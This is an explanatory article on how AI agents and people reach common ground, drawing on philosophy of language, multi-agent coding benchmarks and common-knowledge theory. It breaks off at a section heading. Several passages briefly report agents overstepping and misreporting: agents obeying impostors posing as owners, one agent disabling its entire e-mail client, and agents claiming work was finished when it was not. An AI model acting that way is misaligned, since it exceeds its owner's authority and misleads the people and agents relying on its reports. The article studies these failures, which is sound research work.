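# Shared context and common interpretation among AI agents and people

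## What does it mean for agents to interpret a situation alike?

Shared context is the information that several agents have in common and use when they act together. An agent is a person or an AI system that observes, decides and acts. Many AI agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, and companies assign several of them to one task, often alongside people. Each agent acts on its own interpretation of the situation, which is what it concludes from a message, a record or a state of affairs about what is true and what it should do. These interpretations can come to differ. A common proposal for preventing this is a shared-context layer, a store or channel outside the agents that all of them can read and that is meant to give them the same basis for interpretation. It can be a plain log file or a database of plans and definitions.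 Much of the theory behind the proposal comes from philosophers, linguists and psychologists who studied how people in conversation come to rely on the same background.

Suppose a shop sells an item and records "Ship the order by Friday" in a log that the warehouse agent, the customer-service agent and the customer can all see. The warehouse agent takes the entry to mean that the parcel must leave the building by Friday. The customer-service agent and the customer take it to mean that the parcel must arrive by Friday. The warehouse agent hands the parcel to the carrier on Friday afternoon and closes the job as done. The carrier needs two working days, so the parcel arrives on Tuesday and the customer is angry, even though the warehouse agent met the deadline as it understood it.

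### Three conditions

"They were on the same page" can mean at least three things here:

- Same information: every agent has the same messages and facts before it.
- Same interpretation: the agents take those messages and facts to mean the same for what is true and what to do.
- Knowledge of the others' interpretation: each agent knows how the others read them.

When the agent is software, "takes" and "knows" need not imply any inner life. The system only has to act on one reading and be able to predict which reading another agent will act on.

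In the story above, the agents have the same information but interpret it differently. In a variation, the warehouse agent also reads the entry as a deadline for arrival and plans to dispatch on Wednesday, but the customer-service agent has dealt with warehouses before and assumes that this one uses "ship" in its trade sense. When the customer asks, it answers that the parcel will probably come on Tuesday. The customer needs the item on Saturday, cancels, and buys elsewhere. This time all the agents interpreted the entry alike, and the sale failed because one was wrong about how another had read it.

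The reverse is also possible. A customer-service agent that knows how the warehouse uses the word can work with that usage instead of changing it. It can write "Wednesday" in the log where it would have written "Friday", and the parcel arrives on time. Agents that know they read a word differently may therefore do better than agents that read it alike without knowing that they do.

People differ even over the meanings of plain words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one target, either an animal such as a finch or a US politician. Each participant then saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to the target. Participants answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, yet two people picked at random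 agreed only about half the time. From these answers, the researchers estimated that at least ten to thirty distinct variants of a common noun's meaning exist in the population. Participants also overestimated how many people out of a hundred would agree with each answer.

Similarity judgements about finches differ from instructions in a warehouse, and two people who disagree over whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will probably still point at the same bird. The overestimate of agreement matters more here, because it shows that people can misjudge how others interpret things without any sign of the error. Writing may make the overestimate worse. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments suggesting that people overestimate how well they communicate over e-mail, particularly when conveying tone and emotion. The last two trace this overconfidence to the difficulty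 of stepping outside one's own perspective. Someone who writes "by Friday" already knows the intended meaning when rereading the line, so it seems clear.

### Common ground

The shop lacks what philosophers of language call common ground. This is what the parties to a conversation take for granted together and take each other to take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses an example to distinguish it from merely shared information. Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message. Both men have the same information, but neither knows that the other has it. If Betty had sent one message to both of them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them.

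The standard definition of common ground comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) defines accepting a proposition as treating it as true for some reason. Belief is the simplest reason, but there are others. A proposition is common ground in a group when every member accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, every member believes that all accept it, every member believes that all believe this, and so on. Common knowledge has the same structure but is stricter, because members must know the proposition and nobody can know something false. Since acceptance doesn't require belief, common ground can include useful fictions. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob can see that the glass holds mineral water, but he may accept her description anyway because he knows which man she means. Agents can treat a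 planning assumption in a shared log the same way. For example, they may plan around a standard transit time of two days while doubting that it holds for a particular parcel.

Stalnaker uses possible worlds, complete ways that things might be, to represent what a group's accepted propositions leave open. In lecture notes for an MIT linguistics course, Stephenson (2009) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. The common ground is a set of propositions, and the context set is the set of worlds compatible with all of them. Each new proposition the parties accept removes worlds from the context set. If everyone in the shop takes it for granted that the warehouse will carry out the entry, three ways the week might go are enough to show the disagreement.

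| Parcel leaves | Parcel arrives | Open if "ship" means dispatch | Open if "ship" means arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Friday | yes | yes |
| Friday | Tuesday | yes | no |
| Monday | Wednesday | no | no |

The customer-service agent presupposes that only the first row is open and that everyone agrees on this. The warehouse agent presupposes the same of the first two rows. Stalnaker gives a rule for finding the common ground in the simple case where it is just common belief. Let S₁ be the set of worlds compatible with what agent 1 believes to be common belief, S₂ the same for agent 2, and so on. The worlds compatible with the actual common belief are the union S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ …, so a proposition belongs to the common belief only if each member believes that it does. Here the union contains the first two rows, so the parties have in common only that the parcel will leave by Friday. Arrival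 by Friday is not common ground, although two of the three parties are sure that it is.

Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and he points out that this can happen without any of them noticing. A party who notices can correct the other or go along with the other's presupposition. Sometimes, though, a listener can tell that the speaker is presupposing something but not what it is. For example, Alice gestures at a group of women and says that "she" is the senior senator from California. Bob did not see clearly where Alice pointed, so he cannot go along with her presupposition and has to ask which woman she means.

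In a shared-context layer, reading a log cannot settle whether its entries are common ground among the agents that use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simplest picture of common ground as a glass container of information that is equally available to everyone, and a shared log closely fits that picture. The encyclopedia's objection to the picture also applies to the log. The set of worlds that represents two people's common ground may be identical to the set that represents what they merely happen to believe separately, so the contents alone don't show whether something is common ground. One would also have to find out who has read the entries, and who is aware of whose reading. In Stalnaker's contrasting case, the power fails in a room where two people are sitting, and it is at once common belief that the lights have gone out, because each is aware of the other as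 it happens. A log entry that each agent opens alone, at a different hour, is closer to Betty's separate e-mails.

A set of possible worlds also can't distinguish a promise from a prediction. If Barney promises to mow the lawn, the promise rules out exactly the worlds in which he doesn't mow it, and so does a prediction that he will. Some philosophers therefore describe common ground in terms of commitments, which specify who owes what to whom. "Ship the order by Friday" specifies only what is owed. The warehouse agent may read it as an instruction from a manager, and the customer may read it as a promise from the shop.

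### Grounding

Stalnaker's account defines common ground but leaves open how people reach it. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) address that question in *Grounding in Communication*. They use "grounding" for the joint work by which speakers establish that the listener has understood. In one of their recorded conversations, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. On their analysis, Alan's first sentence was only a presentation and did not yet count as asking her. The contribution was complete only when Barbara had accepted it by giving evidence that she understood. Before that point, a listener may be in any of four states: she has not noticed that the speaker said anything, has noticed but not heard it correctly, has heard it correctly but not understood it, or has understood what the speaker meant.

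The warehouse agent had read every word of the entry correctly, and a read receipt would have confirmed only that. Clark and Brennan hold that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just an absence of complaints, and the most telling evidence is often the listener's next move. When Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him, the question shows that Chico heard the words but took "meet" to mean an appointment rather than an introduction. A reply of "okay" from the warehouse agent would not have revealed the problem, but if it had replied "carrier collects Friday at four", the customer-service agent would have seen the problem in time.

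Checking can't make understanding perfect, so the grounding criterion requires only that the parties mutually believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Grounding is therefore a matter of degree, and how much evidence of understanding people want depends on the stakes. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man who will want strong evidence that his friend has understood their arrangement if he hates being stood up in public. The parties may also want different amounts of evidence. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied. For a birthday present, the customer presumably wants stronger evidence than the warehouse does.

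The medium affects how easily people can check that they understand each other. Face to face, a nod takes almost no effort and arrives at the right moment. People can revise letters and e-mail before sending them and review them later, but sender and reader are not together, and in Clark and Brennan's account the reader of an e-mail has to imagine the context in which the sender wrote it. A shared log likewise preserves the words but gives the writer little evidence of how anyone interpreted them.

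### Theory of mind

The customer-service agent could have caught the error without any reply if it had considered how the word "ship" would be understood in a warehouse. This takes theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or knows. The classic test for it in children uses a false belief. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's version, a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer. The toy is moved to a cupboard while Jill is away, and the child is asked where she will look when she comes back. Younger children consistently answer the cupboard, where the toy is, while older children answer the drawer, where Jill left it. Children all over the world make this change, typically in the preschool years.

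The test works only if Jill's belief is false. If she were right about the toy, a child could predict where she would search from the facts alone, without considering what she believes. The customer-service agent in the shop faces the same kind of problem, but about what the entry means rather than where a toy is. To predict what the warehouse will do on Friday, the agent must set aside its own interpretation of the entry and use the warehouse's.

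### What a shared layer could be expected to do

Agents' interpretations need only be compatible for a given task, meaning that the actions they lead to fit together. Requiring identical interpretations would be too strict. As the first row of the table shows, a warehouse that always dispatches two days early will satisfy the customer under either reading of "ship", and the difference may never be noticed. The warehouse also doesn't need to share the customer's idea of the item. *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate without agreeing in their concepts, discusses what philosophers call the division of linguistic labour, in which speakers of one language differ in expertise and therefore in their knowledge of words. But interpretations that are compatible in one case may not be in another. The linguist William Labov, whose work Marti and colleagues cite, found that people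 disagree more about atypical cups and bowls than about typical ones. Similarly, agents whose readings of "ship" give the same result for every early dispatch will disagree about the first parcel that leaves on a Friday.

Agents can also understand each other fully and still conflict. Suppose the warehouse agent knows that the entry means arrival by Friday, knows that everyone else reads it that way, and knows that they know. Its manager judges it on freight costs, and sending a half-empty lorry on Wednesday is expensive, so it waits until Friday anyway. There is no misunderstanding for a definition or a further entry to correct. Stalnaker observes that even a liar needs common ground, because the victim needs enough information to interpret the lie.

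The claim for shared-context layers can take a weak or a strong form. The weak form is that agents reading from a common record will interpret their situation less differently than the same agents without one, which experiments can test by comparing agents with and without the layer. The strong form is that the layer is enough to prevent divergence, without further checking between the agents or any model of one another's beliefs. If the layer holds only messages, the Friday entry is a counterexample to the strong form. Adding the definition "ship: hand over to the carrier" would have settled that dispute, but the agents would still have to interpret the definition. They could disagree, for example, about whether a parcel counts if the carrier collects it at 11 p.m. on Friday, after the depot has closed. People stop asking such questions when they judge from each other's responses that their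 understanding is good enough for the purpose. The strong claim requires a record to replace that judgment, while the weak claim only requires the record to inform it.

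## What goes wrong when agents' beliefs and interpretations diverge?

Misunderstandings between agents are convenient to study in programming, because automated tests can show whether two pieces of work fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks for pairs of coding agents, which are LLM agents that read, edit and run programs. In each task, the two agents work on different features (small additions or repairs) in the same open-source software, and each agent sees only the description of its own feature. The features average about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the two features were compatible. In 77.3% of the tasks, though, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes.

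The two agents work at the same time in separate copies of the code. Neither can open the other's copy, but they can send each other free-text messages, which appear in the recipient's prompt at its next step. When both finish, a program merges their changes, and a small language model cleans up trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. A task counts as solved only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent gets both descriptions and builds both features. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of solved tasks.

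| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

The paper reports that the two leading models succeed about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half their rate alone. Skill at coding didn't prevent this drop. MiniMax-M2, a middling coder, lost the largest share of its solo success rate. The gap between solo and paired success was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, partly because a single agent rarely succeeds on the hardest tasks either, so the rate can't fall much further.

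In the version of their paper for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, Khatua and colleagues add two results that bear on whether splitting a job in two makes it harder no matter who does it. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, where agents solved three. And on tasks where each agent could complete its own feature alone, the best models still failed about half the time when working together. Most of those failures must come from how the two pieces of work fit together.

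### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Letting the agents message each other made almost no difference to how many tasks they solved, even though they used up to a fifth of their steps on messages. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks both with and without messages. Claude pairs solved 25.9% with them and 27.3% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same lines. When Khatua and colleagues used only an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. Pairs without messages did as well once the benchmark's software repaired the conflicts automatically, so messages would have saved some work in a project where someone has to repair conflicts by hand. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Runs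 without conflicts also contained more references to specific line numbers.

Khatua and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing spatial coordination, which is agreement about where each agent will edit, from semantic coordination, which is agreement about what the code should do. Line numbers are enough for spatial coordination but not for semantic coordination.

A task from Jinja, a library for filling in templates, illustrates the difference. Jinja has a function that sorts items into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, which they should by default. Agent 2 had to add an option for reversing the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function, so the agents had good reason to talk. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all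 about line numbers and who would edit which range. Agent 1 mentioned the correct default once. Agent 2 put both options into its own copy to avoid a conflict, then reported the function's signature with the opposite default, and neither agent noticed the mismatch.

Agent 2's report was the sort of evidence that Clark and Brennan describe, and the mistake was visible to anyone who looked. Evidence of a misunderstanding is only useful if the agent that receives it checks it against its own intended meaning.

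### Causes in fifty failed runs

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication.

An expectation failure occurs when one agent has clearly stated what it is doing and the other acts as if the first were not doing it. In one run, agent A said it would edit prompts.py and call a function that agent B was writing. B said where in the code it would insert its part. The merge failed because A didn't use this information and kept working as if B's code would not exist.

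In a commitment failure, an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in its function, and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and could not have discovered the problem, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. Better modelling of the first agent would have helped only if it had led the partner to distrust the report.

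Communication failures are breakdowns in the exchange between agents. In one case, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both agents went ahead on assumptions that might have been incompatible. The agent that asked was better off than the others in these examples because it at least knew that something was unsettled.

The three percentages come from only 50 runs (21, 16 and 13 cases), so the order of the causes could well change in another sample. Assigning the causes also took judgement. The researchers used GPT-5 to label visible symptoms of failure, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question, across many runs. Human experts agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases, but the researchers thought the underlying causes needed too much interpretation for this method.

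Their rule for labelling symptoms probably understates how often interpretations diverged. A failure counts as a coordination failure only if the conversation contains evidence of it. If the evidence is only in the code, the rule treats the failure as one agent's coding error. Two agents that silently take the same word in different senses leave no evidence in the conversation, so the rule would count the warehouse agent's reading of "ship" as that agent's own mistake.

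Khatua and colleagues also suggest that expectation failures might be so common because developers train language models to be wary of claims they cannot check, since users sometimes try to mislead them. But an agent working in a separate copy has to rely on its partner's word about code it cannot see. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. Wariness can also be the right response, as shown by the check that was ticked off but never written. The agents lacked a contract, a recorded agreement that one of them could have checked, such as the exact line of code that the other promised to leave in place.

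### Larger teams

Adding agents lowered the success rate on 46 tasks from three task sets, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently much easier than the benchmark as a whole, where pairs did far worse, and 46 tasks are too few to establish a general rate of decline. Some decline is also expected if every extra agent adds a feature that has to pass. If each feature passed independently of the others and two passed together 68.6% of the time, three would pass together about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The observed figures are lower, which suggests that the agents did interfere with each other.

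The decline was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how well models plan for teams that act in a physical environment. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively steady as teams grew, while the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. So the steep fall in the coding experiment may be partly due to its older models and the separate copies of the code.

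### Results with newer models

Developers have replaced all the models in the January study with stronger ones. In May, CooperBench (2026), the project that maintains the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. A single agent solved 56% of them. Two equal agents that could exchange code through git, a system that records and merges file changes, solved 51%. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad solved 61%. After the team's other agent had finished, the lead kept working and combined the two features into one version.

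Pairs had gone from doing about half as well as a single agent to trailing it by a few points, and a team with a lead did better than one agent. The new model alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a second report, on a subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench ran GPT-5.5 in pairs that could not share code, much as in January. They solved 27% of the tasks, about half the 51% that a single agent solved. Pairs that could see each other's work through git solved 56%. The project puts the noise in these small runs at about seven percentage points either way, too little to account for the 24-point gap between a single agent and the pairs that could not share code.

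The advantage of teams is less certain. When the project ran GPT-5.5 with a different agent program, the lead-and-member team solved 58% of the 50 tasks and a single agent solved 56%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Pairs with git solved only 42% with that program.

More than a quarter of the benchmark's task pairs may also be broken. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 pairs for this reason before testing its own system, which turns a team's past collaboration problems into enforced working rules. This is a reason for caution about the benchmark's absolute success rates, but it matters less for comparisons between one agent and two on the same tasks. On 47 tasks that allowed a comparison with the same model, *Relic*'s two-agent system solved 28 and a single agent solved 26.

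Newer agents still sometimes agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to build. In one run of the lead-and-member team with the second agent program, CooperBench found 22 failures in which the two sets of changes merged without textual conflict but the result was wrong, for example because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. In 32% of the pairs using Git on the full set, the two agents ended with identical code. The project attributes this to agents copying each other's work until one of the two features disappears, which leaves both with the same wrong code. However, the project's later report describes pairs with identical code as likely to pass, presumably because both agents had merged the two features properly.

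### Evidence from other systems

The MAST taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), covers a broader range of failures than a benchmark of paired programmers shows. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specification issues made up 41.77% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.94% and task verification problems 21.30%. Those shares come from a little over 200 recorded runs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,600 runs from seven agent frameworks, where the shares may differ.

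Even taken at face value, the 36.94% figure doesn't measure how many failures came from false beliefs about a partner. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists the kinds of failure in that category, including withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, drifting away from the task, and acting against one's own stated reasoning. The last can happen to an agent working alone. An agent might ignore another's input because it misunderstood it, lacked the skill to use it, or never received it. MAST describes what went wrong in the transcript but doesn't identify which of these causes was responsible.

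Shared instructions can also contradict themselves. One of the CooperBench project's own configuration files told agents not to merge their partner's work, because the benchmark would do so automatically, but another passage told the lead agent to merge it. In one failed task, the lead's changes contained every line its partner had added. An agent could have understood these instructions perfectly and still not known what to do. Removing the contradiction didn't improve the success rate, which went from 58% to 53%, a difference within the noise.

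Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough unless the agents are also better organised. The GPT-5.5 results fit that view fairly well, since pairs succeeded more often mainly when the arrangement changed. The systems in MAST, however, have the advantage of a common workspace and an orchestrator (a program or agent that assigns the work). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have private information and act for different principals (the people or organisations they serve). Some of the failures it describes are sharper forms of those in MAST. For example, a lead agent that stays silent resembles one that fails to ask for clarification. Others have no counterpart in MAST, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. An act can also serve one principal faithfully but be a failure from another's point of view, so it may be impossible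 to label a run as a failure without first deciding whose goals count.

Mistakes about whom an agent serves are common in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study with few of a benchmark's controls. Its LLM agents had e-mail accounts, lasting memory, and access to a chat server and to their own computers. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, the person with administrative authority over it. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

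Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and in one of the eleven case studies, someone posed as the owner. A name displayed in a chat does not prove authority, but an agent can act as though it does. All the agents in such a channel might see the same words from the same account and still be mistaken about who is entitled to give orders.

In another case, an agent had to keep information in an e-mail confidential. It had no tool for deleting e-mails, so it disabled its whole e-mail client without properly checking whether the information was gone. More generally, Shapira and colleagues report that some agents said they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A person who believes such an agent is in the same position as the coding agent that trusted its partner's tick.

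A study like this shows that a failure is possible, since one clear instance is enough, but it can't measure how often the failure happens when nobody is trying to cause it. The agents also resisted some attacks. Shapira and colleagues describe one agent rejecting an attempt at manipulation and a case of agents coordinating over suspicious requests. They caution that they use words like "believed" as shorthand for observable behaviour.

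### Belief, skill, protocol and incentive

Many of these failures look the same from outside. Suppose again that the shop's customer receives a parcel on Tuesday that was due on Friday. The warehouse agent may have misread "ship". It may have understood the entry but miscalculated the carrier's transit time. The software may have rejected the entry because of a badly formatted date, so the warehouse never saw it. Or the agent may have understood everything but waited to keep freight costs down. The table sorts these causes by what would have prevented the failure.

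| Cause | What is wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent acts reasonably on a false view of the facts, the message or its partner | Correcting the view, provided that the agent then acts on the correction |
| Skill | The agent has the right view but cannot do the work | A more capable agent or an easier task |
| Protocol | A message or result never arrives in a usable form | Repairing the format or the channel |
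| Incentive | The agent understands and is able, but something rewards a different action | Changing what it is rewarded for |

A shared-context layer mainly addresses the first cause. It may help with the third if it replaces a worse channel, but a clearer record won't make an agent better at arithmetic or change how its manager judges it.

Agents can hold false beliefs about things other than their partners. In one CooperBench run, an agent knew its partner was adding functions to a section of code but was wrong about how the merge would work. It rewrote the section and told the partner that the merge would combine their changes cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the partner's functions were missing from the result. The category of expectation failures also covers agents that never took in what their partner had told them and agents that took it in but didn't act on it. Transcripts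 rarely show which happened, so theory-of-mind tests are needed to tell the two apart.

Researchers can estimate how much skill contributes by testing an agent without its partner, as CooperBench does in its single-agent comparison. A stricter version uses the tasks on which each agent can complete its own feature. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes another control in its design, giving some agents the tests that their own code must pass. This removes most doubt about what each agent has to build, but the agents still have to fit the two parts together.

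An agent can seem silent or indifferent when its messages fail because of protocol errors. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), the software rejected about half of the messages sent by agents running on the model Luna, usually because the agent had used the wrong field name or addressed a colleague who didn't exist. For agents on two other models, Sol and Terra, the rate was at most 1%. To a colleague waiting for one of Luna's lost messages, the sender would have seemed not to communicate. Older systems also made formatting errors. In *MASLab* (2025), answers in the wrong format accounted for 57% of the errors that one system, running on a small model from 2024, made on a set of mathematics problems. In CooperBench, 72% of the failed GPT-5.5 pairs with git produced code on which no tests could run. The agents' beliefs may have contributed to that, but this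 result alone doesn't show it.

Agents that serve different interests may fail to cooperate because of their incentives, even when they understand the rules and each other. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, failed to cooperate unless the game included a mechanism to support it, and so did two models that don't reason this way. The older GPT-4o was more cooperative.

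Sorting real failures into these categories is harder than defining them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. When several language models judged the same failed outputs under the same definitions, they sometimes disagreed about the cause. An experiment can identify causes better than a transcript can by changing one thing at a time, as CooperBench did when it ran the same model with and without shared code. The improvement from 27% to 56% with shared code shows that access to the partner's work mattered, but not how much of the gain came from more accurate beliefs about the partner and how much from having a practical way to combine the code.

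## Can exchanging information bring agents to the same view in principle?

Failures in real systems often have several causes, but theorists have studied a simpler case in which agents are honest, reason perfectly, want to coordinate, and differ only in what they have observed. Their results show the most that exchanging information can achieve. Unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge, however many arrive. But agents who start from the same assumptions can bring their opinions close together in a limited number of messages, provided they are talking about the same thing.

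### Knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose the world is in one of nine states, numbered 1 to 9. Agent A can tell only whether the number is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and agent B only whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each division is called an information partition, and its parts are called cells. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state in the agent's current cell. When the true state is 1, A's cell is {1,2,3} and B's is {1,2,3,4}, so both know that the number is at most 4.

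The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines mutual knowledge as a fact that every agent in a group knows. The agents need not know what the others know, as with Betty's separate e-mails to Fred and Barney. In the number example, B does not know that A knows the number is at most 4. As far as B can tell, the number could be 4, in which case A would be in the cell {4,5,6} and would think 5 and 6 possible.

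Partitions also give a finite way to test whether a fact is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. We list the true state, then keep adding every state that some agent cannot distinguish from one already on the list. From state 1, A's cell adds 2 and 3, B's adds 4, A's adds 5 and 6, B's adds 7 and 8, and A's adds 9. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state on the final list, so the only common knowledge A and B have is that the number is between 1 and 9.

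In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) arrange such states of group knowledge in a hierarchy. The lowest level is distributed knowledge, which a group has of a fact if someone who pooled everything its members know would know it. If the true state were 4, that would be the only state in both agents' cells, so they would have distributed knowledge of the exact number although neither knew it. At the next levels, someone knows the fact, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up to common knowledge. If several processors share one memory and know exactly what it contains, all these levels coincide. People presumably hope a shared log will achieve this. The levels are distinct when each processor has its own memory and learns from messages, and an agent that reads a log and then works from its own copy is in that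 position.

Announcing a fact can change what a group knows even if every member already knew the fact. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob are the only children in a group with muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are. All the children could already see mud, but before the announcement Alice could not rule out that her own forehead was clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. After the announcement, Bob would answer "yes" to the first question if he saw no mud. He answers "no", so Alice works out that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way about her, and both answer "yes" to the second question. If the father had instead told each child privately, without the others noticing, it would not have helped them.

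### The coordinated attack

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals wait on separate hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not agreed on a plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. Their only messenger may get lost or be captured.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A has the same doubt. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived.

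No plan can avoid this. Suppose a plan could guarantee a joint attack, and consider the case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must be delivered, because otherwise B never hears of the attack. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived and so attacks either way. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must also attack either way. The generals would therefore have attacked with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest possible.

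Halpern and Moses prove that generals who follow a correct plan must have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. They also prove that if delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot create any common knowledge that would not have arisen without them. The same holds if every message is sure to arrive but may take any length of time. Agents with a shared clock can still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

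Even a small uncertainty about timing prevents common knowledge. Suppose processor R2 sends processor D2 a message that arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both know this. R2 must wait a second to be sure that D2 has the message. D2 doesn't know how long the message took, so it must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. R2 can be certain of that only two seconds after sending. Every further level takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge. They would have it after one second if the message always took exactly that long, or if they shared a clock and R2 included the sending time in the message. Practically every real system has some uncertainty of this kind. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even people cannot gain common knowledge of a new fact, since children who hear their father speak don't all understand him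 at the same instant.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which a long chain of confirmations is not as good as common knowledge in practice. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* has two players, Lizzi and Joanna. Suppose that under normal conditions (51% probability), each earns 2 if both follow the old plan, and under changed conditions (49%), each earns 2 if both follow a new plan. A player who follows the new plan alone loses 4, and every other result is worth 0.

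Only Lizzi learns which conditions hold. If they have changed, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms the message, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has the same small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are normal (probability 0.51) or Lizzi's message got lost (0.49ε). Normal conditions are more likely, so Joanna keeps to the old plan. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. Vanderschraaf (2002) uses Bayes' theorem in *Supplement to Common Knowledge* to show that the chance Lizzi's message was lost is ε / (ε + (1 −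 ε)ε), or 1/(2 − ε), which is slightly more than half. If it was lost, Joanna is following the old plan. The new plan would therefore earn Lizzi less than 2 × ½ − 4 × ½ = −1 on average, so she keeps to the old plan although she knows that conditions have changed. If Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation, she reasons the same way about Lizzi. The argument repeats for every higher number of messages, so perfectly rational players will not switch to the new plan even after a hundred confirmations.

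*Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. This doesn't mean actual people would behave this way. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) argues that common knowledge belongs to ideally rational people, who differ in kind from ordinary people, and that theories about the ideal kind don't predict what ordinary people do.

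The result also depends on one player having to inform the other. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that the mediator writes to both players when conditions change, and each message fails independently with probability ε. Neither player learns whether the other's message arrived, but a player who receives one knows that the other probably did too. If both players switch when they get the message, switching earns each recipient 2(1 − ε) − 4ε on average, which is positive as long as ε is below one third. But if each expects the other to ignore the mediator, both will keep to the old plan, so coordination is possible but not guaranteed. A log that all agents read is more like this mediator than like a chain of confirmations,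 which suggests that reaching every reader reliably matters more than collecting acknowledgements.

### Weaker substitutes and a log read at different times

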